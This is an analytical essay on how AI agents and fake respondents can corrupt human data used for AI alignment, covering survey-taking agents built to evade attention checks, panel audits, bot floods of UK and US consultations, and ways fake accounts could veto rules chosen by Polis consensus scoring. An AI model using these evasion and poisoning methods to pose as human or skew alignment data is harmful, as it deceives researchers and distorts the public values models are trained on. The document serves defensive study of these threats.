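Outsiders can't audit how OpenAI uses votes from ChatGPT's feedback button. They can notice that a model has changed, as many did with GPT-4o, but can't tell whether votes caused the change or who cast them. OpenAI says that the relative weighting of its reward signals shapes a model's behaviour. However, its two accounts of the GPT-4o update don't include the weight given to thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes before or after it withdrew the update, how many votes it used, whether it limited the influence of a single account, or how it screened for manipulation. OpenAI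 also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but didn't explain how it would measure that. Without these details, nobody outside the company can work out how many false votes it would take to change ChatGPT.

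## AI agents in human survey panels

Anyone can press a feedback button or vote on Arena, but a company recruits the members of a panel and usually pays them. Prolific, which recruits participants for researchers, advertises that it has checked every participant's identity. A developer who distrusts open votes might therefore use a panel instead.

One pool of participants can supply data for several baselines. The same people may say in a survey how an AI system should behave, take a test that a developer uses to compare a model's score with a human one, and rate the model's answers. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes online research platforms as standard infrastructure for collecting human input, including for AI alignment. For example, Kirk and colleagues used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people for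 PRISM, a 2024 dataset of ratings of conversations with language models.

AI agents that join a survey panel affect each baseline differently. On a test where people average 70% and agents average 95%, filling a tenth of the places with agents raises the "human" score to 72.5%. With ratings, the developer is also partly comparing the model with itself if a panel member asks ChatGPT to rate ChatGPT's answers.

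### An artificial respondent

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that completes online surveys while posing as a person. Its outer layer reads the survey page, turns pictures and video into text, and enters answers at a human pace. The inner layer, a language model (OpenAI's o4-mini in the main tests), chooses the answers. For each survey, the model receives an invented person's age, education, income, state and other details, drawn in proportions based on census figures. It keeps a record of its earlier answers so that later ones agree with them.

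The answers were consistent with one another. Average reported rent rose from $591 a month for the poorest invented people to $2,154 for the richest. An invented 88-year-old reported having children but spending no time at their sports events, because the children had grown up. Older survey bots often answered at random, so researchers could find them by looking for contradictions.

Researchers also use attention checks, which are questions that anyone who reads them properly should get right. Westwood gave the agent 20 of these 300 times each, and the agent made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8%. Another check, called a reverse shibboleth, asks for something a language model can do easily but most people can't, such as writing code in an old programming language. The agent declined 97.7% of these tasks, as most people would.

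To save time, Westwood generated the answers for these tests directly from the language model, without running the layer that operates the survey page. The 99.8% therefore shows only that the answers look human, not that the agent's typing and mouse movements would. *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), an announcement from his university, Dartmouth, states that every detection method then in use failed to identify the agent. Later tests of similar agents don't support such a broad claim.

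### How few responses change a result

Westwood then calculated how many false responses would have changed the predicted winner in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential election. The number ranged from 10 to 52. Westwood did not insert false responses into any real poll.

The numbers are small because the race was close. If one candidate leads by a share *L* of *n* respondents, an attacker needs slightly more than *Ln* added responses for the other candidate to reverse the result. The seven polls had an average of 1,599 respondents, so erasing each percentage point of the lead takes about 16 responses, and 52 would reverse a lead of just over three points.

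Such an attack is also hard to notice afterwards. Adding 52 responses for one candidate to an evenly split poll of 1,599 people raises that candidate's share by about 1.6 points. Chance alone can move the share by about 2.5 points in either direction, so repeating the poll with another panel wouldn't reliably reveal the attack. Westwood calculated that pushing the result beyond the margin of error in the other direction would take 55 to 97 responses.

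Averaging several polls offers only limited protection. In Westwood's simulation, an attacker reached only five of ten polls and added fewer than 30 responses to each sample of 1,500. This was enough to make a narrow lead in the average look like a tie.

The same arithmetic applies to surveys about AI. If a share *v* of all responses comes from agents that give the attacker's answer, and a share *p* of the real respondents give that answer too, the result moves by

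$$v(1-p).$$

In the earlier example, 80% of a panel said that an assistant shouldn't help a user read a partner's private messages. If the panel has 1,000 members, adding 32 agents that disagree lowers the figure only to 77.5%, and reversing the majority takes more than 600. But if the members split 51% to 49%, 21 agents are enough to reverse it. Adding 32 agents would barely affect a monitor that checks for large gaps between a model and the public, but when opinion is closely split, it could lead a developer who follows the majority to write the opposite rule.

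Westwood easily steered the agent by telling it to favour one party in its answers but still report its invented people's party membership accurately. The share of these people who would vote Republican for president in 2028 rose from 38.3% to 97.3% when the agent was told to favour Republicans, and fell to 1% when it was told to favour Democrats. The party membership they reported hardly changed. Pollsters often correct a sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, but this wouldn't remove the bias, because the invented people claim a normal mix of backgrounds.

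Agents can distort results without any such instruction. Westwood used an AI agent to repeat an experiment on whether people are more willing to support a military strike against a country that isn't a democracy. The gap between the two versions of the question was about 34 percentage points for the agent, compared with about 9 among human respondents in an earlier study. The agent also guessed the purpose of the experiment in at least 84% of trials. If a developer asks a panel whether a new model is more honest than the old one, agents in the panel could similarly exaggerate the improvement.

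### Getting inside a panel

Westwood's calculation assumes that the attacker has accounts and that the panel selects them for the survey. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that meeting these conditions is the hardest part of the attack and that Westwood never tested it. They distinguish a person who gets help from a chatbot, an agent that completes a survey after a person gives it the link, and an agent that operates inside a managed panel without human involvement. In their view, Westwood demonstrated only the second.

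To stay in a panel, an agent needs an account with a believable history. Rothschild and colleagues point out that companies such as Prolific and CloudResearch keep a persistent identity for each member, check their devices, and monitor their behaviour over time for unusual patterns across many surveys. These companies could therefore detect an agent even if it passed every question in a single survey.

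Two of the five authors declared an interest. Andrew Gordon works for Prolific, and David Rothschild used to advise it. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected the reply in May 2026, and the reply's authors then posted it unchanged. These facts don't make the distinction wrong, and Westwood concedes part of it, since attackers would have to create accounts and be sampled. But the reply includes no test of how well the panels' defences work.

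Rothschild and colleagues also object that Westwood withheld the code. This is only partly fair, because Westwood published the code that generates the answers and withheld the scripts that submit them to a survey site. Withholding the scripts makes misuse harder, but it also prevents outsiders from testing the complete agent.

An attacker needs more accounts to supply the same share of responses in a larger panel. If a panel invites members at random, an attacker who wants 3% of the responses needs about 3% of the accounts. In their 2026 study, Sehgal and colleagues counted 101,954 active Prolific workers in the United States, so the attacker would need more than 3,000 accounts to place 52 responses in a typical national poll. If a developer has its own panel of 1,000 raters, about 30 accounts would be enough. The attacker also needs far fewer accounts if places go to whoever responds first,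 because an agent can watch for new surveys all day.

Instead of creating accounts, the attacker could pay real members to hand over a survey. These members' accounts already have a verified identity and a long history of human activity. An identity check at sign-up can't prevent this because it confirms who owns the account, not who answers the questions.

### How often panel members use chatbots

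Published estimates of AI use in panels vary widely, partly because they measure different things. Zulkey (2024) reported on research in which about a third of online survey takers said they had used tools such as ChatGPT to answer questions. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, found that 45% of participants in a small trial on Prolific tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open question. Some answers clearly came from a chatbot, including one that mentioned not experiencing confusion the way humans do. But people also copy and paste for other reasons, such as to use a translation tool.

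Sehgal and colleagues had more direct evidence from 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. These workers had donated their ChatGPT histories to an unrelated earlier study and later donated their records of completed surveys, which covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. Sehgal and colleagues matched the chat histories to the survey records by time and used a language model to judge whether ChatGPT had contributed to a response.

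ChatGPT had helped with 1% of the submissions, although 68% of the workers had used it for a survey at least once. Both figures can be true because these workers had completed about 1,750 surveys each. Someone who asks a chatbot for help once in a thousand surveys will probably be counted in the 68%, but has almost no effect on the 1%. The share of submissions matters more for a baseline.

Self-reports seem to miss much of this use. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, 11% said they had ever used AI to help with a study. An indirect method, which hides each person's answer from the researchers, gave an estimate of 14%. About 63% of those surveyed used ChatGPT at least weekly. If 68% of those weekly users had used it for a survey, as in the donated records, the true figure would be at least 43%. But the donors may not be typical, and their long experience gave them more opportunities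 to do so.

The 1% average may also understate AI assistance in alignment work. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI assistance in longer and better-paid surveys, and comparing model answers carefully takes time. They saw only the donors' ChatGPT histories, but 76.5% of donors also used another AI service more than once a month. More than half of the assisted submissions included a subjective response, such as a preference or an evaluation, the kind of answer alignment researchers usually want from people.

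The 21 workers with the most AI-assisted submissions, about 5% of the group, accounted for 64% of the total. Removing them would have cut the share of submissions that were assisted from 1% to 0.4%. But the platform's incentives did little to discourage them, as researchers approved payment for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 for which Sehgal and colleagues could confirm that the instructions prohibited AI. Prolific's optional detector checks only open-ended answers, whereas about half of the assisted submissions involved ratings, multiple-choice answers or other fixed formats.

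Most AI assistance with survey responses comes from people trying to save effort, and they have no common goal. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI help with 10% of responses reduced a measured effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. Coordinated responses can do more damage by reversing the result.

### An audit with verified humans

To find agents in a panel, researchers need tests that agents fail and people pass. Unless they try the tests on respondents they know are human, they can't tell whether a high failure rate means many agents or a bad test. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) therefore gave a survey with 12 tests to 211 people in person, as well as to several kinds of AI agent and members of seven online panels.

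Only five of the 12 tests were useful. Fewer than 2% of the people failed each one, while more than 40% of the commercial agents did. Some of the other tests caught almost nobody, and more than 16% of the verified humans failed the rest. The most effective test flagged answers with unusually fast or even keystrokes, too few keystrokes, or suspicious pasting. Two others hid instructions in transparent text that software can read but people can't see. The remaining two were a multi-part reverse shibboleth and reCAPTCHA, Google's bot-detection tool.

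Zhang and colleagues counted a respondent as a possible agent if they failed any of the five.

| Respondents | Number | Failed the typing test | Failed at least one of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 211 | 0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 9.5% | 14.3% |
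| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Mechanical Turk | 100 | 37.0% | 41.0% |

The samples are small. Prolific's 6% is 12 people, and the false-positive rate alone would predict about five. The difference between Prolific and the verified humans isn't statistically significant. Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, is clearly worse than the others. It stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

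A failed test doesn't prove that an agent answered. The 211 people took the survey in front of research assistants, so they had little chance to misbehave. Someone at home might look up the answer to a reverse shibboleth or paste in text from a website. A person who copies a question into a chatbot may also copy the hidden instruction and then repeat the chatbot's odd answer. The false-positive rate among people at home is therefore probably higher than 2.4%, but the audit can't show by how much. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026), a commentary on the audit, treats the whole range from 6% to 41% as penetration by AI bots, which is more than the data can support.

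Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, led by Gordon and funded by Prolific, that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies but around 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, which suggests they came from simple scripts. When Gordon and colleagues ran chatbots on the survey, the chatbots did better than people on nearly all measures of quality. A researcher who keeps only the best answers could therefore favour chatbots over people.

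That study used a Prolific detector that outside researchers can't examine, and it selected participants with good records. Westwood declined to take part and pointed to Prolific's financial stake in the outcome. Still, both studies found far more problems on Mechanical Turk than elsewhere, and Zhang and colleagues found low failure rates on Prolific without using its detector.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether suspicious responses changed a result. At the end of the survey, they asked how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI. Respondents who failed a test gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. On Mechanical Turk the average was 2.33, well above the 0.86 of the verified humans, but it fell to 1.22 after they removed everyone who had failed. The choice of whom to remove can therefore change the conclusion. The high ratings may still have been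 sincere, since a person who uses a chatbot for surveys might think it acceptable.

### Agents built to pass

Undetected agents could make the panels appear to contain fewer agents than they do, so Zhang and colleagues also tested agents designed to evade detection. They gave commercial agents an extended version of Westwood's instructions and asked independent experts to build six more agents without seeing the survey. The five tests caught every one of these agents when it worked alone. The result held for an open-source agent without the restrictions that commercial products may have. Typing was enough to expose them all, which is consistent with a gap in Westwood's experiments, where most answers never went through a survey page.

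Agents evaded detection more often when a person helped them. The tests missed a third of the assisted attempts by ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, though Zhang and colleagues warn that a flaw in the survey's design may have lowered the detection rate for these attempts. They also note that their tests may not catch people who use a chatbot for only some answers.

One last expert knew all the tests and could practise on the survey, and none of the tests caught the resulting agent. The expert didn't try to evade reCAPTCHA, because doing so would have violated web browsers' terms and conditions, so the result covers only the other four tests. The agent took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1.

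### Whom the cost deters

Zhang and colleagues argue that AI agents are unlikely to be common in survey panels because they are too slow and too expensive to make money. The argument is convincing when applied to people who run agents for the pay. An agent that costs $6.23 per survey loses $5.23 if the survey pays $1, but one that costs five cents, as Westwood's did, would make money until the tests caught it.

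An attacker who wants to change the result doesn't need to make a profit. At $6.23 each, 52 responses cost about $324, or $272 after subtracting what the panel pays for them. Ten responses cost $62. Adding 30 responses to each of five polls, as in Westwood's simulation of a polling average, would cost about $935. These sums exclude the cost of getting accounts, which may be much larger, but a company or government could easily afford the agents. The extra time hardly slows an attacker, who can run several agents at once. The $324 is close to the $440 that Huang and colleagues estimated for rigging an undefended leaderboard.

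Even for people seeking pay, the cost of running an AI agent may not remain a deterrent. Tchernichovski and Jacoby point out that this cost has fallen quickly. The agent would break even on a $1 survey once its cost fell by 84%, which would take about 16 months if costs halved every six months.

A survey's tests are a bigger obstacle than the price for someone with a political or commercial motive. An agent like Westwood's can produce 52 responses for $2.60 when a survey uses only attention checks, but it will probably fail tests that the attacker doesn't know, however much the attacker spends on running it. The agent that cost $6.23 succeeded because its designer knew what it had to avoid.

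### Keeping the tests unpredictable

Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers vary their tests and keep developing new ones. A panel company could give each respondent a random selection from a large private collection of tests. Suppose an attacker's agent can pass half of the tests, each respondent gets five, and any unfamiliar test exposes the agent. Only one agent in 32 would get through. To place 52 responses, the attacker would need about 1,660 attempts, which would cost more than $10,000 and expose some 1,600 accounts.

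Keeping the tests secret conflicts with normal scientific practice, in which researchers publish their methods so that others can check them. Tchernichovski and Jacoby note that the operators of agents can learn from each published set of tests which behaviour to suppress. Zhang and colleagues made their materials public, so their five tests may already be weaker than the audit suggests. As a compromise, researchers could publish how often verified humans fail each test, but release the test itself only after retiring it.

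Surveys will need new tests for AI agents as models improve. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* (Anders, Buder and colleagues, 2026) describes one based on a famous optical illusion, in which two equal circles seem to differ in size because of the circles around them. In the test, the two circles really do differ in size, which people see easily. The agents tested recognized the illusion and answered that the circles were equal. A designer who has read about this test can prepare an agent for it.

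*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested three commercial agents and found that Claude refused to take part all 30 times when the survey explicitly asked for authentic human answers. Such a request is easy to add, but it won't stop an attacker who uses a different model.

Each new test also needs a trial on verified humans. On most of the panels, the tests that more than 16% of people failed would have done more harm than the agents did. Westwood warns that harder puzzles tend to exclude people with less education and non-native speakers. If a developer removes these groups from a survey about AI, the baseline shifts towards everyone else's values even without an attack.

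### Checking who the respondents are

Since tests of behaviour may stop working, a panel can also try to verify that each respondent is a real and distinct person. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* tested one way to do this. In November 2024, Pew surveyed 11,114 adults from sources that let people sign themselves up, and asked for their names and addresses to compare with a national voter file. About half of the respondents agreed, and Pew matched 73% of those to the file. It discarded the rest of the sample, which was 64% of all respondents.

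After the check, the share of respondents who had answered yes to at least 10 of 15 questions, a sign that they weren't answering truthfully, rose from 7% to 12%. Many honest people had kept their address private, and some dishonest ones had supplied details that matched, possibly someone else's. Trap questions, such as whether the respondent had visited the International Space Station, reduced the share to 1%.

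Correctly removing bad responses can still make a survey result less accurate. The unscreened sample showed Donald Trump and Kamala Harris tied at 48%, although Trump had won by about two points. Removing respondents who failed the trap questions gave Harris a three-point lead. The sample had contained too many genuine Harris supporters, but people who answered carelessly or falsely had largely offset this error because they tended to claim that they voted for the winner.

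Pew's test mostly concerned fraud by humans, and its voter check is much weaker than the continuing checks that Rothschild and colleagues describe. The operator of a managed panel can limit how many surveys an account completes, detect when several accounts share a device, and ask members to reconfirm their identity. Westwood wants panel companies to disclose how often they take these steps, since customers can't otherwise tell whether a panel is carefully managed.

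Stricter checks could use video or eye tracking to confirm that a person is present throughout the survey. Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect such checks to remain expensive to fool, but they warn that undocumented workers, political minorities and others with reason to avoid being on a register would be most likely to refuse them. A panel without these people is a poor baseline for public values, particularly on questions about surveillance or how an AI system should treat minorities.

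Another defence is to choose the respondents instead of letting them sign up. Pew Research Center recruits its own panel by random sampling, allows one account per person, and sends each member fewer than two surveys a month on average. It estimates that someone who used AI to answer them would earn about $22 a month, compared with a hypothetical $30,000 from five automated accounts on sites that anyone can join. An attacker who doesn't care about money still can't apply to join and would have to find existing members and persuade them to cooperate. Recruiting every rater this way would be too expensive for most alignment datasets, but a developer could use such a panel for the closely divided questions, where a few dozen false responses matter most.

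## Bots in public consultations and public input on AI values

Public consultations usually accept answers from anyone, unlike managed panels, whose organizers choose whom to invite. A government publishes its proposals with an online form, then reports what share of respondents agreed. AI companies have begun to ask the public how their models should behave, and a developer could use the answers as a monitor's baseline. Nobody has documented an attack on one of these AI projects, but governments have dealt with fake responses for years.

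### The UK consultation on smoking and vaping

In October 2023, the UK government asked the public about phasing out tobacco sales and curbing vaping among children. The consultation was open for eight weeks and drew 118,756 responses. The health department classed 90,835 of them as coming from bots and analysed the other 27,921. According to the UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), 79.6% of the remaining respondents who answered a question about restricting the sale of disposable vapes supported restrictions and 18% opposed them.

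Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath analysed the episode in the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026. They calculated that if the department had counted every response, 81.3% would have appeared to oppose the restrictions. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) calls the episode the first documented case of large-scale automated interference in a formal public health consultation.

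The campaign was much larger than it needed to be to reverse the majority. If all 27,921 remaining respondents answered the question, supporters led by about 17,200, so slightly more fake opponents than that would have been enough. The bots sent more than five times that many responses. A far smaller campaign would have reversed the result on a closer question, where 47% of respondents supported restricting vape flavours and 51% opposed it, a gap of about 1,100 people.

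### What gave the bots away

The department examined both what the responses contained and how they arrived. It flagged responses whose data did not fit the path a person would follow when filling in the form by hand. Many were duplicates that arrived in quick succession from a few IP addresses.

The answers were also nearly uniform. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a news report on the study, gives details that Maani and Gilmore obtained through a freedom of information request. None of the flagged responses contained written text. All but two answered exactly three questions, and over 99.9% of those opposed the restrictions. In the same number of responses, the respondent reported hearing of the consultation on social media.

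Maani and Gilmore could not check the department's classification. The department refused their request for all the responses because of the cost. It then refused a narrower request for the bot responses, saying that the law exempted the metadata and demographic details. It finally released a summary table and a file with the content of the answers. Outsiders can therefore see that the flagged answers look alike, but not when or where they were sent from.

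The missing data matters because an automated response may still come from a real person. A campaign website could collect a click from each supporter and use a script to submit identical answers for them. Those answers would also skip the normal path through the form and come from a few IP addresses. Nothing in the published evidence supports this explanation over the department's, but the metadata would be the best way to test it. Maani and Gilmore cite an earlier UK consultation, on plain cigarette packaging, in which organised campaigns supplied 665,989 of 668,433 responses.

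Fake responses could also have been counted as genuine. A more careful bot, which varied its answers and used a separate internet connection for each response, might have got its responses into the 27,921. But more than 60% of those responses would have to be fake and in favour of restrictions to overturn the result on disposable vapes.

### An unknown sender and an unknown technology

Nobody has publicly identified the sender. Maani and Gilmore wrote that they could not attribute the responses to a source, an intention or a commercial sponsor from the information they had. They think the scale and one-sidedness of the responses suggest a coordinated campaign, and note that the tobacco industry has organised mass submissions before. That history is a reason to suspect the industry, but it is weak evidence, since a vape seller or a single annoyed customer could have had the same motive.

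The department had asked every respondent to declare any links to the tobacco industry, and 307 did. It summarised their views but gave them no weight in its decisions. It did not ask about links to the vaping industry. Maani and Gilmore recommend more explicit questions about conflicts of interest. These would help with respondents who answer honestly, but a sponsor using bots to conceal its involvement could falsely deny any conflict.

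*The Guardian* described the responses as the work of AI bots. Bot Mutiny points out that the study does not name any technology. A short script that repeats three multiple-choice answers would have been enough, and such scripts are much older than language models. The case is good evidence that someone automated the responses, but it is of little use for judging whether a government could detect an agent like the one Westwood built for surveys.

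An AI tool may have played a larger part in a more recent consultation, on the European Union's tobacco rules. The National Committee Against Smoking's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026) describes an investigation by Dutch journalists. They reported that the tool generated a very large share of nearly 90,000 responses, and that Philip Morris International had set it up while concealing its identity. The committee is a French anti-smoking group, so it has a stake in the story.

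### Stolen names in the United States

In the UK case, the form of the responses gave them away. Fake comments sent to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in 2017 looked more convincing because many carried real people's names and addresses. The FCC received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all content equally. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million were fake.

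Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports where they came from:

| Source | Fake comments | Position on net neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign that the broadband industry paid for | More than 8.5 million | Against |
| A 19-year-old student | More than 7.7 million | For |
| Unknown | More than 1.6 million | For |

The fake comments were almost evenly split, with about 9.3 million for net neutrality and 8.5 million against. An official who looked only at the balance between the two sides might have noticed little wrong, even though fake comments outnumbered genuine ones by about four to one. A large number of fake comments also does not necessarily mean a powerful sponsor. The student, working alone with automated software, produced nearly as many as an industry campaign that cost $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per comment.

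This was astroturfing, meaning organised activity made to look like spontaneous public opinion. The broadband group hired marketing companies that were supposed to recruit people to the campaign with gift cards and other rewards. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), the companies instead made up responses under the names of real consumers without their consent. One company copied personal details stolen in a data breach and posted online. Law & Crime, a legal news site, describes a comment in the name of a New York man who had died seven years earlier.

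The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm had direct knowledge of the fraud, and so did not find that they had broken New York law. Three of the marketing companies agreed to pay a total of $4.4 million and to change how they run such campaigns. An AI developer that hires a company to gather public opinion could be in a similar position. A company paid for each response has a reason to invent some, even when its client wants honest data.

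### Weighing arguments instead of counting them

An agency can reply that none of this should matter, because it is supposed to weigh arguments. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026), written by two former US officials, makes this point. Federal rulemaking law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive, and it focuses on the substance of the distinct arguments. An agency that strictly followed this principle would give a million copies of one comment no more weight than a single copy. It would give the UK bots no weight, because they wrote no text.

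The reply is strong for technical rules. If one engineer shows that a proposed safety limit would damage a common type of pump, the agency should take that seriously even if nobody else mentions it. Marcum and Paine add that a large number of comments can hide the few that contain useful information, though they accept that totals roughly indicate support and draw attention to a proposal.

That attention is useful to anyone who wants to influence a decision indirectly. The broadband campaign wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. He needed a large number to cite in public, whether or not anyone at the FCC learned anything from the comments.

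Until September 2026, a person could inflate the comment count on Regulations.gov, the US government's main website for public comments, without any bots. The site asked people who attached a file how many persons or entities the file represented. They could enter any number up to 999,999, and the site added it to the displayed total. In a test described in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) raised one total from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants, when the true number was a little over 164,000. The agency that runs the site removed the question on 4 September and relabelled the total on 10 September.

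Officials also tend to count how often an argument appears, even when they read the responses. The UK government grouped written answers by theme and judged how strong a theme was among organisations by how often it came up. Someone could make a theme look stronger by using a language model to write a thousand different versions of one argument, and a rule that discards exact duplicates would not catch them.

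Weighing arguments is at best a partial defense against fake respondents when the data is about values. Suppose a developer wants to know whether an assistant should tell users bluntly that a business plan is poor or break the news gently. The developer can learn from people's arguments about consequences it had missed, such as users giving up on plans that needed only small changes. But after everyone has heard the arguments, some people will still prefer bluntness and others tact. If the developer wants its model to reflect what the public prefers, it has to know how many people hold each preference, and fake respondents distort that count.

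### How public answers became rules for AI

Anthropic ran such an exercise, called Collective Constitutional AI, in 2023 with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. A constitution here is a written list of principles that Anthropic uses in training. The model compares possible answers against the principles, and training favours the answers that fit them better. Anthropic had written its existing constitution itself and wanted to see what the public would write.

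The organisers used a survey company to recruit about 1,000 American adults who, as a group, resembled the population in age, gender, income and geography. They also screened for some familiarity with generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote to agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed statements that were hateful, irrelevant, duplicated or technically unworkable.

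Anthropic then selected statements with broad agreement, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions for training. For instance, a statement that the AI should not say racist things became an instruction to choose the least racist response. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution and compared the two models.

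In its public-input project of August 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to rank several possible answers to prompts on sensitive subjects and explain their choices. It compared their rankings with those of an AI model that applied the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Where the rankings differed, OpenAI drafted possible changes to the document, and its staff adopted some of them.

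Both projects recruited their participants, so an attacker could not have flooded them as easily as the UK form. The attacker would have had to get into the recruitment pool, which raises the problem of AI agents in survey panels. Staff also made the final decisions, which provides some protection because a reviewer would notice an absurd new rule. But a reviewer is much less likely to notice the absence of a sensible rule that narrowly failed to win enough agreement.

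### Group-aware consensus

Anthropic did not rank statements by their overall share of agreement. If 80% of participants belong to one like-minded group, that group can give any statement a high overall share even when everyone else objects. Polis therefore offers a score called group-aware consensus, which is higher when a statement has agreement across groups.

Polis does not ask people which group they belong to. It applies PCA, the method in the traffic detector, to everyone's votes and places people who vote alike in the same group. In Anthropic's project, it found two groups. For each statement, Polis estimates the share of every group that agrees and multiplies the shares:

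$$\text{score}=P_1\times P_2\times\dots\times P_k.$$

If 80% of one group and 70% of the other agree with a rule, its score is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If only 10% of the second group agree, the score falls to 0.08, however large the first group is. A minority can therefore block a rule it strongly opposes.

Fake accounts can use the same protection to lower a statement's score. Suppose an attacker creates enough accounts with a distinctive voting pattern for Polis to treat them as a third group, and only 5% of them agree with the statement. The score falls from 0.56 to 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.028, even though the real participants have not changed their minds.

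The size of the fake group hardly matters once it exists. Take 1,000 real participants, divided equally between the two groups, so that 75% of them agree with the statement. Adding 50 fake accounts with 5% agreement lowers the overall share only to about 72%. To avoid extreme estimates from very few votes, Polis adds one imaginary agreement and one imaginary disagreement to each group's votes:

$$P_g=\frac{\text{agreements}+1}{\text{votes}+2}.$$

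This correction offers little protection here. Eighteen accounts that all disagree give (0 + 1)/(18 + 2), which is 0.05.

Getting Polis to treat the attacker's 18 accounts as a separate group is harder. If it places them in the second group instead, agreement there falls from 70% to about 68%, and the score drops only from 0.56 to 0.54. To form a separate group, the accounts have to vote alike on many statements and differently from everyone else. The number of accounts needed depends on how the real votes are spread, and neither company's project provides a measurement of it.

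A fake group can veto a statement more easily than it can promote one. Its share of agreement cannot exceed 1, so multiplying by it never raises a score. If the organisers keep every statement above a fixed score, the attacker can only remove rules. If they keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring statements, removing one lets another in:

| Statement | Real groups | Score before | Fake group | Score after |
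|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.028 |
| B | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.342 |

Statement B now ranks well above A, although both real groups prefer A.

Fake accounts could raise a statement's score by causing Polis to merge real groups that disagree. Suppose 90% of a 900-person majority and 20% of a 100-person minority agree with a statement, giving it a score of 0.18. If a group of fake accounts is so different from everyone else that Polis puts all the real participants together, 83% of the merged group agrees. If the fake accounts then all agree too, the score rises to about 0.83, because the minority's disagreement is no longer counted separately.

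An organiser could limit the veto by giving each group influence in proportion to its size. One way is to raise each group's share of agreement to the power of its share of participants before multiplying. With 48% of participants in each real group and 4% in the fake one, statement A's score would fall only from 0.75 to 0.67. But a real community that makes up 4% of the population would have just as little influence, which defeats much of the purpose of looking at groups.

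Checking the accounts themselves avoids this choice. The organiser can recalculate the scores with each group left out in turn. If one small group alone decides whether a rule passes, staff can ask its members to confirm their identity before accepting or overriding the veto. The organiser would have to treat a refusal carefully, since members of a real minority may have good reasons not to identify themselves.

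### Choosing participants by lot

Random selection makes it much harder to create a group of fake participants, because the organiser draws names or addresses from a register and invites only those people. Pew Research Center uses random selection for its panel, and governments use it for citizens' assemblies.

For example, suppose an organiser invites 20,000 people from a register of 50 million and 5% accept, giving 1,000 participants. An attacker who controls 1,000 entries on the register can expect to receive 0.4 invitations. To get 50 places, they would need about 125,000 entries, even if they accept every invitation. On an open form, they would need only 50 accounts. The attacker could still try to buy real participants' votes, so the organiser should keep the names private until voting ends.

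Random invitations also reach people who would never look for a consultation. In the UK exercise, people aged 45 to 54 supplied 24.3% of the individual responses after the department removed the bots, though they make up 13.2% of the population. Those aged 75 or over supplied 2.4% but make up 8.7%. An organiser could correct for this by giving each respondent in the older group about 3.6 times as much weight, but an attacker's fake respondents would get the extra weight too if they claimed to be that age.

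If only one in 20 people invited says yes, the participants may still have more free time or stronger opinions about AI than the rest. The organiser can raise acceptance by paying people for their time, offering childcare and visiting those who do not reply, but all of this costs money. Registers also leave out some people, such as those without a permanent address. A company with users around the world has no worldwide register to draw names from.

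### Identity checks and their price

An organiser who keeps the form open to everyone can ask respondents to prove who they are. Ireland's health department did not do this when it consulted on vaping in 2023 and 2024. It wanted views only from residents of Ireland, but the consultation was also publicised abroad, including by a US lobbying group with links to the tobacco industry. The Irish Times' *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions, government told* (2024) reports that the department received 15,821 responses. The department had collected no identifying information, so it could not tell whether any were fraudulent, and it accepted every respondent's statement that they lived in Ireland.

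Checking names and addresses against a public register could have caught many of the fake names that the student used in comments to the FCC, but it would have passed many of the 8.5 million comments that used real people's details. A stronger check requires people to prove that they control something, such as a home address, by entering a code that the organiser posts there. This would have stopped the marketing companies too, because they had people's details but no access to their post. It would not stop a company from paying real residents to respond.

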